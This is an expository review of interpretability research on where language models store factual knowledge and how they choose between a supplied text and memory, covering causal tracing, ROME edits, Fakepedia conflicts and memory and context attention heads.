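W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse directs the change towards activation patterns that are rare for other subjects. If we multiply W′ by k*, the fraction cancels and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, as intended.

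On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence is weak evidence of where the old fact was stored. It would be better evidence if edits worked best where tracing locates the fact.

### Editing away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They measured the success of an edit as the share of the possible improvement in the new answer's probability:

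rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, because the average tracing effect is largest in the early layers. For many individual facts, though, the effect was largest in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME's edits still worked, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect at that layer raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

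Nearly every edit with ROME succeeds, which leaves hardly any variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit made the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is close to what tracing itself does.

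These results show that the layer a fact is traced to isn't necessarily the best one to edit. They also mean that a successful edit doesn't confirm where a fact was stored, since a strong enough change at one layer can apparently override what several others contribute.

The tracing results remain valid, and Hase and colleagues still think tracing reveals where the model carries factual information as it processes a prompt. They also note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. They traced and edited only feed-forward layers, so their results don't show that facts are stored elsewhere. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that some happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, though Hase and colleagues admit it would be surprising, since reordering a transformer's layers badly damages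 the model.

### From the subject to the answer

A stored fact still has to reach the position where the model answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues described how in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, summarise and partly retest that work. For a prompt such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in", the sequence runs roughly as follows:

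1. At the last token of the name, feed-forward layers enrich the vector with attributes of the person, of which her country of birth may be one.
2. Information about the relation, "was born in", moves to the final position.
3. Attention heads at the final position extract the attribute that fits the relation, in this case "Sweden".

The evidence came partly from attention blocking. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60%, and blocking its attention to the other tokens in the early layers lowered the probability by about 45%.

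On this account, attention heads perform the last step of recall, although the fact comes from a feed-forward layer. The first step is not always confined to the subject. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) reviews later work on prompts where the relation comes after the subject, as it does here. In these prompts, the model can also add attributes at the relation's tokens and at the final position, and deeper attention components store some of the factual knowledge alongside the feed-forward layers.

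Another problem is that a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. It could answer "Sweden" because "Astrid Lindgren" sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues looked at the 1,209 facts that earlier studies had used with GPT-2 XL. They judged that the model probably relied on shortcuts of this kind for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

They then built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models:

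- **Exact recall:** the answer is correct, stays among the model's top three across at least five wordings and triggers none of their checks for shortcuts. The subject is also popular enough on Wikipedia that the model has probably memorised the fact.
- **Heuristics:** the model is just as consistent, but the person is invented, so there is no fact to remember.
- **Guesswork:** the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but appears for only one of the wordings.
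- **Generic text:** the sentence continues with an ordinary word and not with a fact.

Only exact recall showed the clear peak in middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. For guesses and generic text, the most important feed-forward layers were late ones at the final position. For heuristics, no position was decisive, perhaps because this set mixes answers suggested by the name with answers suggested by the wording of the question.

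Blocking attention from the final position to the subject also affected the sets differently. It reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. The other tokens mattered less for exact recall, and more for guesses, than the 2023 study had reported.

This supports the storage account's most specific claim, since the middle layers stand out when the model has probably memorised the fact. It also shows that averages can mislead. When Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of 330 recalled facts, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses, they got the familiar peak at the last subject token, although only a third of the sample was exact recall. If late feed-forward layers contribute to an ungrounded answer, the model may be guessing rather than remembering.

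The main uncertainty is whether part of the difference between recall and guessing comes from the model's confidence. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that exact recall tends to come with higher probabilities, and that their results depend on whether they look at high- or low-probability answers within each set. Their filters also don't catch every shortcut, so some heuristic answers may have been counted as recalled facts.

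### Diffusion models and drug groups

The tracing evidence so far comes from models that generate text from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every position can use the words on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared each with a left-to-right model of similar size.

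In a left-to-right model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the subject's whole name. In a diffusion model, every position has access to it, so there is less reason to expect the last token to be special. Yet Park and Jo found the same site in all four models: early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token. LLaDA is better evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of its partner, Qwen2.5, and could have inherited the pattern.

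But the effect was weaker in the diffusion models. In each model, the effect also peaked higher for the most confident third of answers than for the least confident third, though at the same location. So Park and Jo compared the models on facts for which the right answer had a similar probability before corruption. The table gives the peak effect, as a percentage of the lost probability, for three of their nine probability bands.

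| Probability before corruption | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 | Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The diffusion model had the lower peak in every band. Park and Jo conclude that this model spreads recall over more layers and positions. But they corrupted subjects with noise, so the gap could partly reflect how the two kinds of model react to unnatural vectors. The evidence for the location is stronger, because a gradient-based measure and removing feed-forward outputs in windows of ten layers both pointed to the same region. Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the last subject token, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, as Hase and colleagues would have predicted.

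Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report a different location for knowledge of drug groups. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a biomedical model, OpenBioLLM-8B, which of two compounds belonged to a group such as "vasoconstrictor agents". They then patched activations between that prompt and one naming another group, such as "bronchoconstrictor agents", to which the other compound belonged.

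Restoring a single feed-forward layer had little effect, as in earlier studies, so the researchers restored about ten at a time. The effects were largest in early layers and at tokens in the middle of the group's name rather than at its last token. The largest average effect on the difference between the two options' logits was 0.76, where 1 means full restoration.

The wording of the prompts could explain the result for drug groups more simply than the paper's suggestion that they may involve a different mechanism from other facts. In the paper's example, both group names end in "agents", and the words that distinguish them come earlier. In the first layers, the vector at "agents" contains little information about those earlier words, so patching it can't restore much. Causal tracing with noise avoids this problem because it corrupts every token of the subject. A fairer comparison would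 use group names whose last tokens also differ.

They also trained probes to distinguish pairs of groups, such as drugs that stimulate a receptor and drugs that block it. The probes did almost perfectly when they used the sum of the vectors for all the tokens in a name, and much worse on single tokens. But the probes on summed vectors succeeded even before the first layer, when the model has only looked up each token's vector. At that stage they may only be detecting that the names contain different word pieces, so their success is little evidence of pharmacological knowledge.

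### Redundant paths

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

They first looked for the earliest layer after which the subject's vectors needed no further processing. To test a layer, they copied its output at the subject's tokens into all the layers above and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average this worked from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

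Next they searched for a smaller set of layers that was enough on its own to produce the answer. Starting from the subject's initial vectors, they skipped as many layers as possible at each step and filled the skipped layers with values from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. The resulting paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial vectors as a step.

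So a fact usually depended on several layers. This fits the idea that information accumulates across layers, and counts against the idea that a single layer holds a whole fact. The title's claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama, since 78.6% of the paths in Qwen skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama.

The evidence for redundancy is stronger. When the search could end at a later layer, it found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layer 14 and layer 18. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

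Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works by changing a necessary step in the computation, whether or not the fact is stored there. This could explain why edits succeed at layers other than the one identified by tracing.

It is unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody intervenes, and the authors say the paths may be left over from training. How deep these paths went also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the subject's own earlier vectors instead of the values for Bill Gates, the alternative paths ended around layer 18 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen.

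More importantly for the storage account, each step in a path is a whole transformer layer, including its attention heads and its feed-forward part. A layer may belong to a path because it retrieves part of the fact, because it puts the subject's vector into a form that a later layer can use, or because later tokens read information from it. The authors conclude that facts are spread over the parameters of many layers, but their experiment shows only that the computation is spread over many layers. Repeating the search with feed-forward outputs alone would show how much of each path depends on them.

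## Tracing answers to texts that contradict memory

The tracing experiments on stored facts used short prompts with no supporting text, so the model could answer only from memory. Monea and colleagues put a false paragraph before the question and repeated the tracing to see whether a model that ignores the paragraph relies on the same feed-forward layers as a model recalling a fact from a bare prompt. Because the paragraph is false, an ungrounded answer in these experiments is usually true.

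### The Fakepedia texts

Monea and colleagues built each text in Fakepedia from a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). They replaced the object with a wrong one to make a counterfactual triplet. In the direct version, the paragraph states the counterfactual triplet outright and elaborates on it. Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, reproduce one such paragraph, which places Paris in Asia and praises the city's "Asian flair".

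In the two-step version, the text only implies the false triplet. Suppose the target is again that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researchers pick another false triplet with the same relation and object, such as the Space Needle being in Rome. They take the paragraph about the Space Needle and add a linking sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the same city as the Space Needle". (The example is invented.) The model has to combine the two statements to reach "Rome". The researchers sampled 5,340 of the 709,565 texts this procedure could produce.

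The researchers first measured how often models followed the texts. Each model chose between the text's answer and the true one, with the options in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. One version of the prompt included an instruction to use only the text, and the other did not. The table gives the percentage of grounded choices for some of the models.

| Model | Direct, with instruction | Direct, without | Two-step, with instruction | Two-step, without |
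|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 90 | 60 | 49 |
| Llama2-7B | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama2-13B | 84 | 70 | 82 | 58 |
| Llama2-70B | 90 | 73 | 71 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Still, neither size nor general ability predicted grounding among them. Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B are about the same size but behaved in opposite ways, and GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable model in the table, almost never chose the text's answer unless told to.

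Later models still sometimes fail to give the planted answer when a Fakepedia paragraph is in the prompt. Dinh Ho and colleagues collected 248 such items for Llama-3.1-8B, 254 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 180 for Gemma-2-9B. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which used other texts, four of five models followed a single contradicting text in 94% to 100% of cases. The plausibility of the text probably matters, since a paragraph that places Paris in Asia is easier to recognise as false than a fluent report with a wrong date. The rate of grounded answers therefore depends on the kind of text as well as the model.

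The tracing depends on texts that assert the false fact and on answers that are scored correctly. Monea and colleagues checked whether the texts implied the intended statement and report an accuracy of 96%, but Dinh Ho and colleagues still had to remove passages that never assert the false fact or that also refute it. A model that answers "Paris" after such a passage hasn't failed to follow the text. Monea and colleagues scored answers of several tokens by the first token alone. That works for a model that simply completes a sentence, but Dinh Ho and colleagues found that chat models often name the planted answer and then reject it, so they used a judge model to evaluate every answer in full.

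### Masked grouped causal tracing

Monea and colleagues changed causal tracing in two ways and called the result masked grouped causal tracing. First, instead of adding noise to the subject's tokens in the corrupted run, they replaced them with a special non-text token, in practice the end-of-document marker, because they had found that the results depended heavily on the kind and amount of noise. This removes the need to choose a noise level. It doesn't fully solve the problem that Zhang and Nanda raised about noise, because the marker rarely appears in the middle of a sentence, so the model may still process the rest of the prompt abnormally.

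The second change is that they restore many internal values at once. To find the joint effect of a group, we can't just add up the effects of its members, and the last step of the model's computation is enough to show why. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run, and restoring either of two values adds 3 to the answer's logit while leaving all other logits alone. Each addition multiplies the odds of the answer by e³, or about 20:

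- Restoring one value raises the probability from 0.01 to about 0.17, an effect of 0.16.
- Restoring both raises it to about 0.80, an effect of 0.79.

In this invented example, the two single effects add up to only 0.32, less than half the joint effect, even though the contributions to the logit add. Interactions inside the network can also make the joint effect smaller than the sum, for example when two layers supply the same information. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) mentions related work on knowledge conflicts in which the effects of several interventions on a model did not necessarily add up.

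A group can have any shape, such as two layers by two tokens. Monea and colleagues used whole columns, or all layers at one token position. They restored the residual stream, the feed-forward outputs and the attention outputs separately. They measured the normalised indirect effect, which is the share of the lost probability that comes back.

With L layers and K token positions to test, restoring values one by one takes L × K runs for each kind of value, while restoring columns takes K runs. The reported speed-ups are therefore 48-fold for GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, and 32-fold for LLaMA-7B, which has 32.

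Because the method treats all layers as one block, it does not measure the effect of each layer separately. A large effect for feed-forward outputs at the last subject token could come from layer 3, layer 17, layer 45 or all of them together. Blocks of, say, eight layers would have kept some of this detail but would have required six times as many runs in GPT2-XL.

The method also can't measure anything at positions before the first replaced token. A transformer of this type passes information only to later positions, so the values at those earlier positions are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them changes nothing.

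### Feed-forward effects and ungrounded answers

The researchers divided each model's answers into a grounded and an ungrounded group and traced both. To average over prompts of different lengths, they sorted tokens into six categories: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, and the same three for the text that follows it. Tracing three kinds of value in each category gave 18 average effects per group.

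In GPT2-XL and LLaMA-7B (the first LLaMA, not the Llama2-7B in the table above), the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had a high effect when the answer was ungrounded. When the answer was grounded, no single component stood out. For both kinds of answer, LLaMA-7B had high effects at more kinds of token than GPT2-XL did. In GPT2-XL, the final token was often the most important.

Part of the last result follows from the method, because restoring the whole residual stream at the final position always fully recovers the answer. The separate results for feed-forward and attention outputs are more informative because they don't have this problem.

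Many of the 18 comparisons between the two groups showed statistically significant differences at a threshold of 0.01. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce only about 0.2 false positives on average. But with thousands of answers, even a small difference can be significant, so we can infer little from the test about how different the two kinds of computation are.

Monea and colleagues conclude that ungrounded answers involve feed-forward layers recalling a fact at the last subject token, and that grounding is a distributed process without a clear location. The first conclusion relies on an earlier finding by Meng and colleagues that feed-forward layers at this token matter for recall when the model is given no text to draw on.

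### The detector

Monea and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use the 18 effects to tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones. They used 4,000 responses from GPT2-XL, half of them grounded, and chose this model because its two groups had looked the most alike in the plots. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on 80% of the responses. It classified the remaining 800 with 92.8% accuracy.

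A second classifier used only the answer's probability in the clean and corrupted runs. It was 76.3% accurate, making about 190 errors on the same number of responses. The effects therefore contain information that these two probabilities lack. The feed-forward effect at the last subject token was the most useful feature, with 23.4% of the total importance, almost double that of the next feature. The other 17 features shared the remaining 76.6%.

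The detector is good evidence that the traces differ, but its practical value is less clear. On Fakepedia, anyone can tell whether an answer is grounded by comparing it with the paragraph. A detector would be more useful when the text and the model's memory agree, because the answer is then the same whichever one the model used. But those cases have no labels to check the detector against, and results on contradictory texts may not apply to them.

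The method also takes a lot of compute. A prompt with ten tokens from the subject onwards needs a clean run, a corrupted run and 30 restored runs, and the user has to know which words form the subject. A model may follow the text more readily for some relations than for others, so a classifier could succeed partly by identifying the relation from its typical trace. A harder test would have kept whole relations, such as every question about a capital, out of the classifier's training data.

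### Does the effect show that the model recalled a fact?

A high feed-forward effect is weaker evidence that the model recalled a fact than the detector's accuracy suggests, partly because the effect isn't broken down by layer. Saynova and colleagues found that a peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token distinguished exact recall. A column covers those layers together with all the others, including early ones that may only assemble the words of a name. Park and Jo kept the layer detail by restoring windows of layers, but they traced plain facts without a contradicting text.

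A more serious problem is that the effect is measured on a different answer in each group. It is the change in the probability of "Paris" for ungrounded answers and of "Rome" for grounded ones. Suppose the feed-forward layers promote "Paris" equally strongly in both groups, but in the grounded cases attention heads add an even stronger signal for "Rome". Tracing "Rome" would then show only a small feed-forward effect at the subject, even though the model had still recalled "Paris". To find out whether recall is weaker when a model follows the text, we would have to trace "Paris" in both groups.

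The groups also contain different items. A model may ignore the text mainly for famous subjects and follow it for obscure ones, so the strong feed-forward effect could be a property of famous subjects, regardless of the preceding text. The ungrounded group can also contain wrong answers like "Naples", so not all of its answers are recalled from memory.

The presence of a paragraph may matter more than its content. *Three Regimes* cites an experiment that placed an unrelated passage before questions the models could answer correctly without it. Six models stopped giving the right answer in more than 60% of these cases. If irrelevant text disturbs recall this much, a comparison with a paragraph of the same length that doesn't contradict memory would help show which part of the traces is due to the contradiction.

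The tracing results support the claim that when a model gives the true answer despite the text, feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token can restore much of that answer's probability. This fits the account that those layers recall facts, but it would also fit if they only identified the Eiffel Tower and components elsewhere supplied "Paris".

### Is grounding distributed?

The evidence that grounding has no clear location has a different weakness. The researchers corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject's name, but left the word "Rome" in the paragraph. A model can output "Rome" without identifying the building in question, since Rome may be the only city in the text, but it can't easily output "Paris" this way.

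An attention head that copies the paragraph's city, regardless of the subject, would then work just as well in the corrupted run as in the clean one. Restoring its output would have no effect, so masked grouped causal tracing would miss it. Grounding could depend on a few such heads and still look distributed.

The normalised effect is also unreliable in these cases because it divides by the drop in the answer's probability. If the model can still guess "Rome", that drop is small, and minor fluctuations become large percentages. The classifier that used only the clean and corrupted probabilities was right 76.3% of the time, so these probabilities evidently differed between the groups. That doesn't establish that the drop was smaller for grounded answers, but reporting the drop separately for each group would show whether it was. Changing "Rome" to "Madrid" in the paragraph and restoring values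 from the original run would test the grounded answers more fairly.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) use the same items in both conditions of their comparison. They give a model a false statement, such as that London is France's capital, and then ask which city is the capital. The prompt tells the model either to rely only on the statement or to ignore it.

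The statement and the question stay the same, so any difference inside the model must come from the instruction. Other pairs of prompts change only the answer in the text, or change the country asked about while keeping the instruction to ignore the text. The researchers can then look separately for the layers that extract the answer from the text, those that retrieve the answer from memory, and those that select between the two.

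The models were versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2, which the researchers trained on the task until they followed the instruction with 85% to 95% accuracy. Patching attention outputs at the last token narrowed down the layers that mattered for the choice. In a single layer of each model, the researchers then found one direction that encodes it. If u is a vector of length one in that direction and h is the residual stream, the dot product h · u gives the model's current setting. Changing it to a chosen value c means replacing h with

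h′ = h + (c − h · u) u

and leaving everything at right angles to u alone. This could switch the answer between the text and memory. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without the extra training, and on prompts without an instruction, so it isn't just a product of the training task.

This suggests that at least part of grounding has a location. But Minder and colleagues located the choice between two answers, while Monea and colleagues looked for the components that produce the chosen answer. Many heads and layers might find "London" in the text, and many others might recall "Paris", before a single direction in the residual stream determines which one the model gives. Monea and colleagues also note that earlier researchers had switched answers by changing only a few attention heads. The word "distributed" is therefore best restricted to what Monea and colleagues measured,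 which is the effect of whole columns after the subject's name has been removed.

### Removing feed-forward outputs in newer models

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) ran the closest causal test on recent models in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. They gave models that accept both text and images a short false text, followed by a question about a person, building or artwork. The question either named the entity or showed a picture of it. They kept only facts that the model could recall from both the name and the picture when no text contradicted them. The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory despite the false text, first for named and then for pictured entities.

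| Model | Occupation | Country of a building | Artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7 / 24.6 | 2.2 / 83.0 | 5.6 / 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6 / 60.7 | 21.8 / 34.8 | 4.0 / 52.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9 / 77.2 | 88.8 / 98.9 | 25.9 / 74.5 |

Memory won more often for pictured entities in every case. To find out why, the researchers removed the feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens, five layers at a time, and measured

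margin = log P(memory answer) − log P(text's answer)

This margin compares the text's answer with the remembered answer on the same prompt, which the two groups in Fakepedia do not allow. For pictured entities, removing early feed-forward outputs in Gemma and Qwen, or those around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral, moved the margin strongly towards the text. So these layers had been supporting the remembered answer. For named entities, the same intervention moved the margin much less.

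The feed-forward layers might matter less for names, or the text might have suppressed them. To test this, the researchers stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the false text in the lower layers, while the other tokens in the prompt could still attend to it. For named entities, the margin moved strongly towards memory. In a second run, they kept the attention blocked but replaced the feed-forward outputs at the entity with those from the unblocked run, and most of the shift disappeared.

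Paraselli and colleagues conclude that when the entity's tokens can attend to the contradicting text early enough, attention suppresses the feed-forward recall that would otherwise follow. The model needs more layers to identify an entity from a picture, and by then recall has already happened. When the researchers inserted the picture's late-layer vectors into the first layer, the model answered from memory less often, at close to the rate for named entities.

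The margin falls both when "Paris" loses probability and when "Rome" gains it, so it alone cannot rule out that the original feed-forward outputs were promoting the text's answer rather than merely failing to promote the remembered one. The removal experiment counts against this. If those outputs strongly promoted the text's answer for named entities, removing them should have moved the model towards memory, but it moved the model only a little. In Gemma, however, removing fewer than five layers shifted the answers for pictures slightly towards memory, so some feed-forward layers may well support the text's answer.

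These experiments strengthen the evidence that feed-forward layers recall facts in ungrounded answers, because they remove the layers' outputs instead of only restoring them. They also suggest why Monea and colleagues found a weak feed-forward effect in grounded answers. The layers may be contributing less when the model follows the text, not just being outweighed by a stronger signal. But suppression alone doesn't determine which answer the model gives. Blocking attention had a large effect for named entities in Ministral too, yet that model still gave the remembered country for almost nine in ten named buildings.

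Layers that seem unimportant in one kind of conflict can be decisive when the text takes a different form, even if the entity and the fact are the same. When the false statement appeared beside an image and referred to "the entity pictured", and the question then named the entity in words, all three models answered from memory more often. In this setting, removing early feed-forward outputs at the name moved Gemma and Qwen strongly towards the text's answer.

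Birth years were an exception. Removing feed-forward outputs at the entity did not move these answers towards the text, whether the question named or pictured the person. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that models may store birth years differently, or not at all. The second possibility fits poorly with their data, because they kept only birth years that the model could recall without the text. The exception suggests that feed-forward layers at the name do not supply every kind of fact about a person.

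## Attention heads that favour the context or memory

Monea and colleagues restored whole columns of layers, so their results can't show which attention heads bring an answer to the final position. Other researchers have examined heads one at a time, and report that some favour the answer in the supplied text, which they usually call the context, while others favour the remembered answer. In most of these experiments the context is false, as it is in Fakepedia.

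### How to score a head

At the final position, a head adds this vector to the residual stream:

o = Σ A(j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O

The sum runs over all positions j up to the current one. Here x(j) is the vector that the head receives from position j, and A(j) is the share of its attention that goes there. W_V and W_O are the head's weight matrices, which determine what it passes on from each position.

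To score the head, a researcher applies the logit lens to o alone and compares the two answers:

score = o · u(memory answer) − o · u(context answer)

where u(w) is the part of the model's output matrix that belongs to the word w. Suppose the text claims that London is the capital of Poland. A head that adds 1.2 to the logit of "Warsaw" and 0.3 to that of "London" has a score of 0.9. So does a head that adds 0.1 to "Warsaw" and takes 0.8 away from "London", although it mostly suppresses the context's answer and hardly supports the remembered one. (The numbers are invented.)

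The score measures only the head's direct effect, so a head can score zero even if it determines the answer by changing what later heads attend to. The score also doesn't show where a head got "Warsaw" from. The head may store the fact itself, with its own matrices turning "Poland" into "Warsaw", or it may only pass on information about Warsaw that an earlier layer added to the vector at "Poland".

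### Switching capitals with one head

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital of Poland. The 62,992 prompts pair 248 countries with the capitals of other countries.

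The more often a country appeared in Pythia's training data, the more often the model gave its real capital. The model was also less likely to replace the real capital with a frequent false one, such as Beijing, than with a rare one, such as Palikir. So remembered and grounded answers here tend to be about different places, and the same may be true in Fakepedia.

The researchers scored all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts, half of which had led to answers from memory and half to answers from the context. The scores varied between batches of prompts, but a few heads consistently favoured one kind of answer. The researchers chose one memory head and one in-context head from these, based on how many answers they could switch by multiplying each head's output by a suitable number.

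The best intervention multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7. On the full set of prompts, this raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86.2% and lowered remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the in-context head raised context answers by about 12 percentage points, and strengthening the memory head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

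A negative multiplier reverses a head's output rather than removing it, so a head that pushed the model towards "Warsaw" now pushes it away. The 86.2% therefore measures how strongly this head can influence the answer, not how much the model normally depends on it.

The intervention also changed the form of the answers. The number beginning "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those 57,440 gave the false capital. Many of the original answers had named neither city, and most of these just repeated the country's name. Some of the switch may therefore come from making the model repeat the sentence in the prompt, which leads it to the false capital. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar but didn't test it.

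To see what the memory head can write, they decomposed its matrix W_V · W_O into its main output directions and read each one with the logit lens. Many were geographical. One had "Italian", "Italy", "pasta" and "Naples" among its top words. The in-context head showed no such pattern.

The memory head seems to handle place names rather than remembered facts in general. When the researchers applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects, remembered and context answers both became less common and invalid answers became more common. A second head in the same model had a similar effect on capitals, but its output directions were harder to interpret.

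### Pruning heads found by path patching

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question about capitals. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they first blocked the final position's attention to different parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time.

When the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital in the middle and late layers made the remembered answer more likely, as one would expect, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made it less likely. A sentence that puts London in Poland can therefore also help the model answer "Warsaw", because it contains the word "Poland". Blocking attention to the whole sentence would mix these two effects.

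They then looked for individual heads with path patching. To find the heads that carry the context's answer, they used three runs:

1. Run the conflict prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again with an unknown-word token in place of the false capital, and save the outputs again.
3. Repeat the original run with every head held at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

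The head's score is

[P(context) − P(memory)] in the original run − [P(context) − P(memory)] in the patched run

A positive score means that the head contributed to the context's answer. For memory heads, the researchers replaced the country's name instead of the false capital and reversed the two answers in the formula. They held only the other heads fixed, so later feed-forward layers could still change in response to the patch. The score therefore includes effects that pass through those layers, which a score based on the logit lens leaves out.

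To make a model rely on the text, Jin and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads that scored most negatively for the context's answer. To make it rely on memory, they did the same to the heads that scored most negatively for the remembered answer. They used 200 separate prompts to choose what share of heads to remove, and 5% usually worked well, which is about 51 heads in Llama2-7B. They selected the heads using only the capitals questions, then reused them on three other relations. The table gives the average percentages over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper reports the averages for capitals, and the others are calculated from its results for each model.

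| Question | Remembered answers, before and after pruning for memory | Context answers, before and after pruning for context |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 49.7 → 93.7 | 50.3 → 88.8 |
| Official language | 27.2 → 71.2 | 72.7 → 86.7 |
| Country of a city | 37.5 → 54.7 | 62.5 → 87.6 |
| Continent of a country | 28.4 → 54.9 | 71.5 → 79.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that these are universal memory and context heads. The transfer to official languages supports this, since remembered answers increased as much as they did for capitals. The results for the other two relations support it less, and for some models pruning damaged the answers instead of switching them between context and memory. In OPT-1.3B, pruning to favour the context reduced context answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of the answers then matched neither source. In Llama2-13B, pruning to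 favour memory halved the context answers about continents but raised the remembered ones only from 5.6% to 11.9%.

The study compares its pruning method with special prompts, a decoding method and pruning heads chosen by a simpler gradient score, but not with removing random heads from the same layers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish how pruning affects the models' other abilities.

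Still, the result for capitals explains why Yu and colleagues could hardly increase remembered answers by strengthening a memory head. They suspected that this was because the facts are in the feed-forward layers. But pruning the heads that worked against memory increased remembered answers without any change to those layers, so the remembered capital must often have been available already but outweighed by the context's answer.

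### Where the two answers compete

A head can favour the remembered answer without supplying it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues found this in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), using prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with "Google" from the context or "Apple" from memory. They built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact and tested them mainly on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. GPT-2 small preferred the false word from the context in 96% of cases.

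In the early layers, the logit lens showed the true word with its highest logit at the subject ("iPhone") and the false word with its highest logit at its own position in the first sentence. At the final position, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 in the last layer, and the false word's logit became the larger of the two after the fifth layer. Attention blocks contributed more to this difference than feed-forward layers did.

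The most active heads all attended to the false word, "Google", including those that favoured the true word, "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google", and attending more to "Google" strengthened this effect. Ortu and colleagues could therefore strengthen the true answer by increasing a few attention weights from the final position to the false word.

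A score that subtracts one answer from the other would count these heads as memory heads, although they use only the text. Jin and colleagues describe a different kind of memory head. When they applied the logit lens to their memory heads' outputs, the top word was the remembered capital much more often than for their context heads. Both kinds may well exist, and a study should report the two terms of the score separately so readers can tell them apart.

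The prompts may exaggerate the competition, because repeating a sentence almost word for word makes the model more likely to complete it the same way. In their replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, and the false word's logit fell markedly. It also fell when they changed the word "Redefine" at the start of the prompt.

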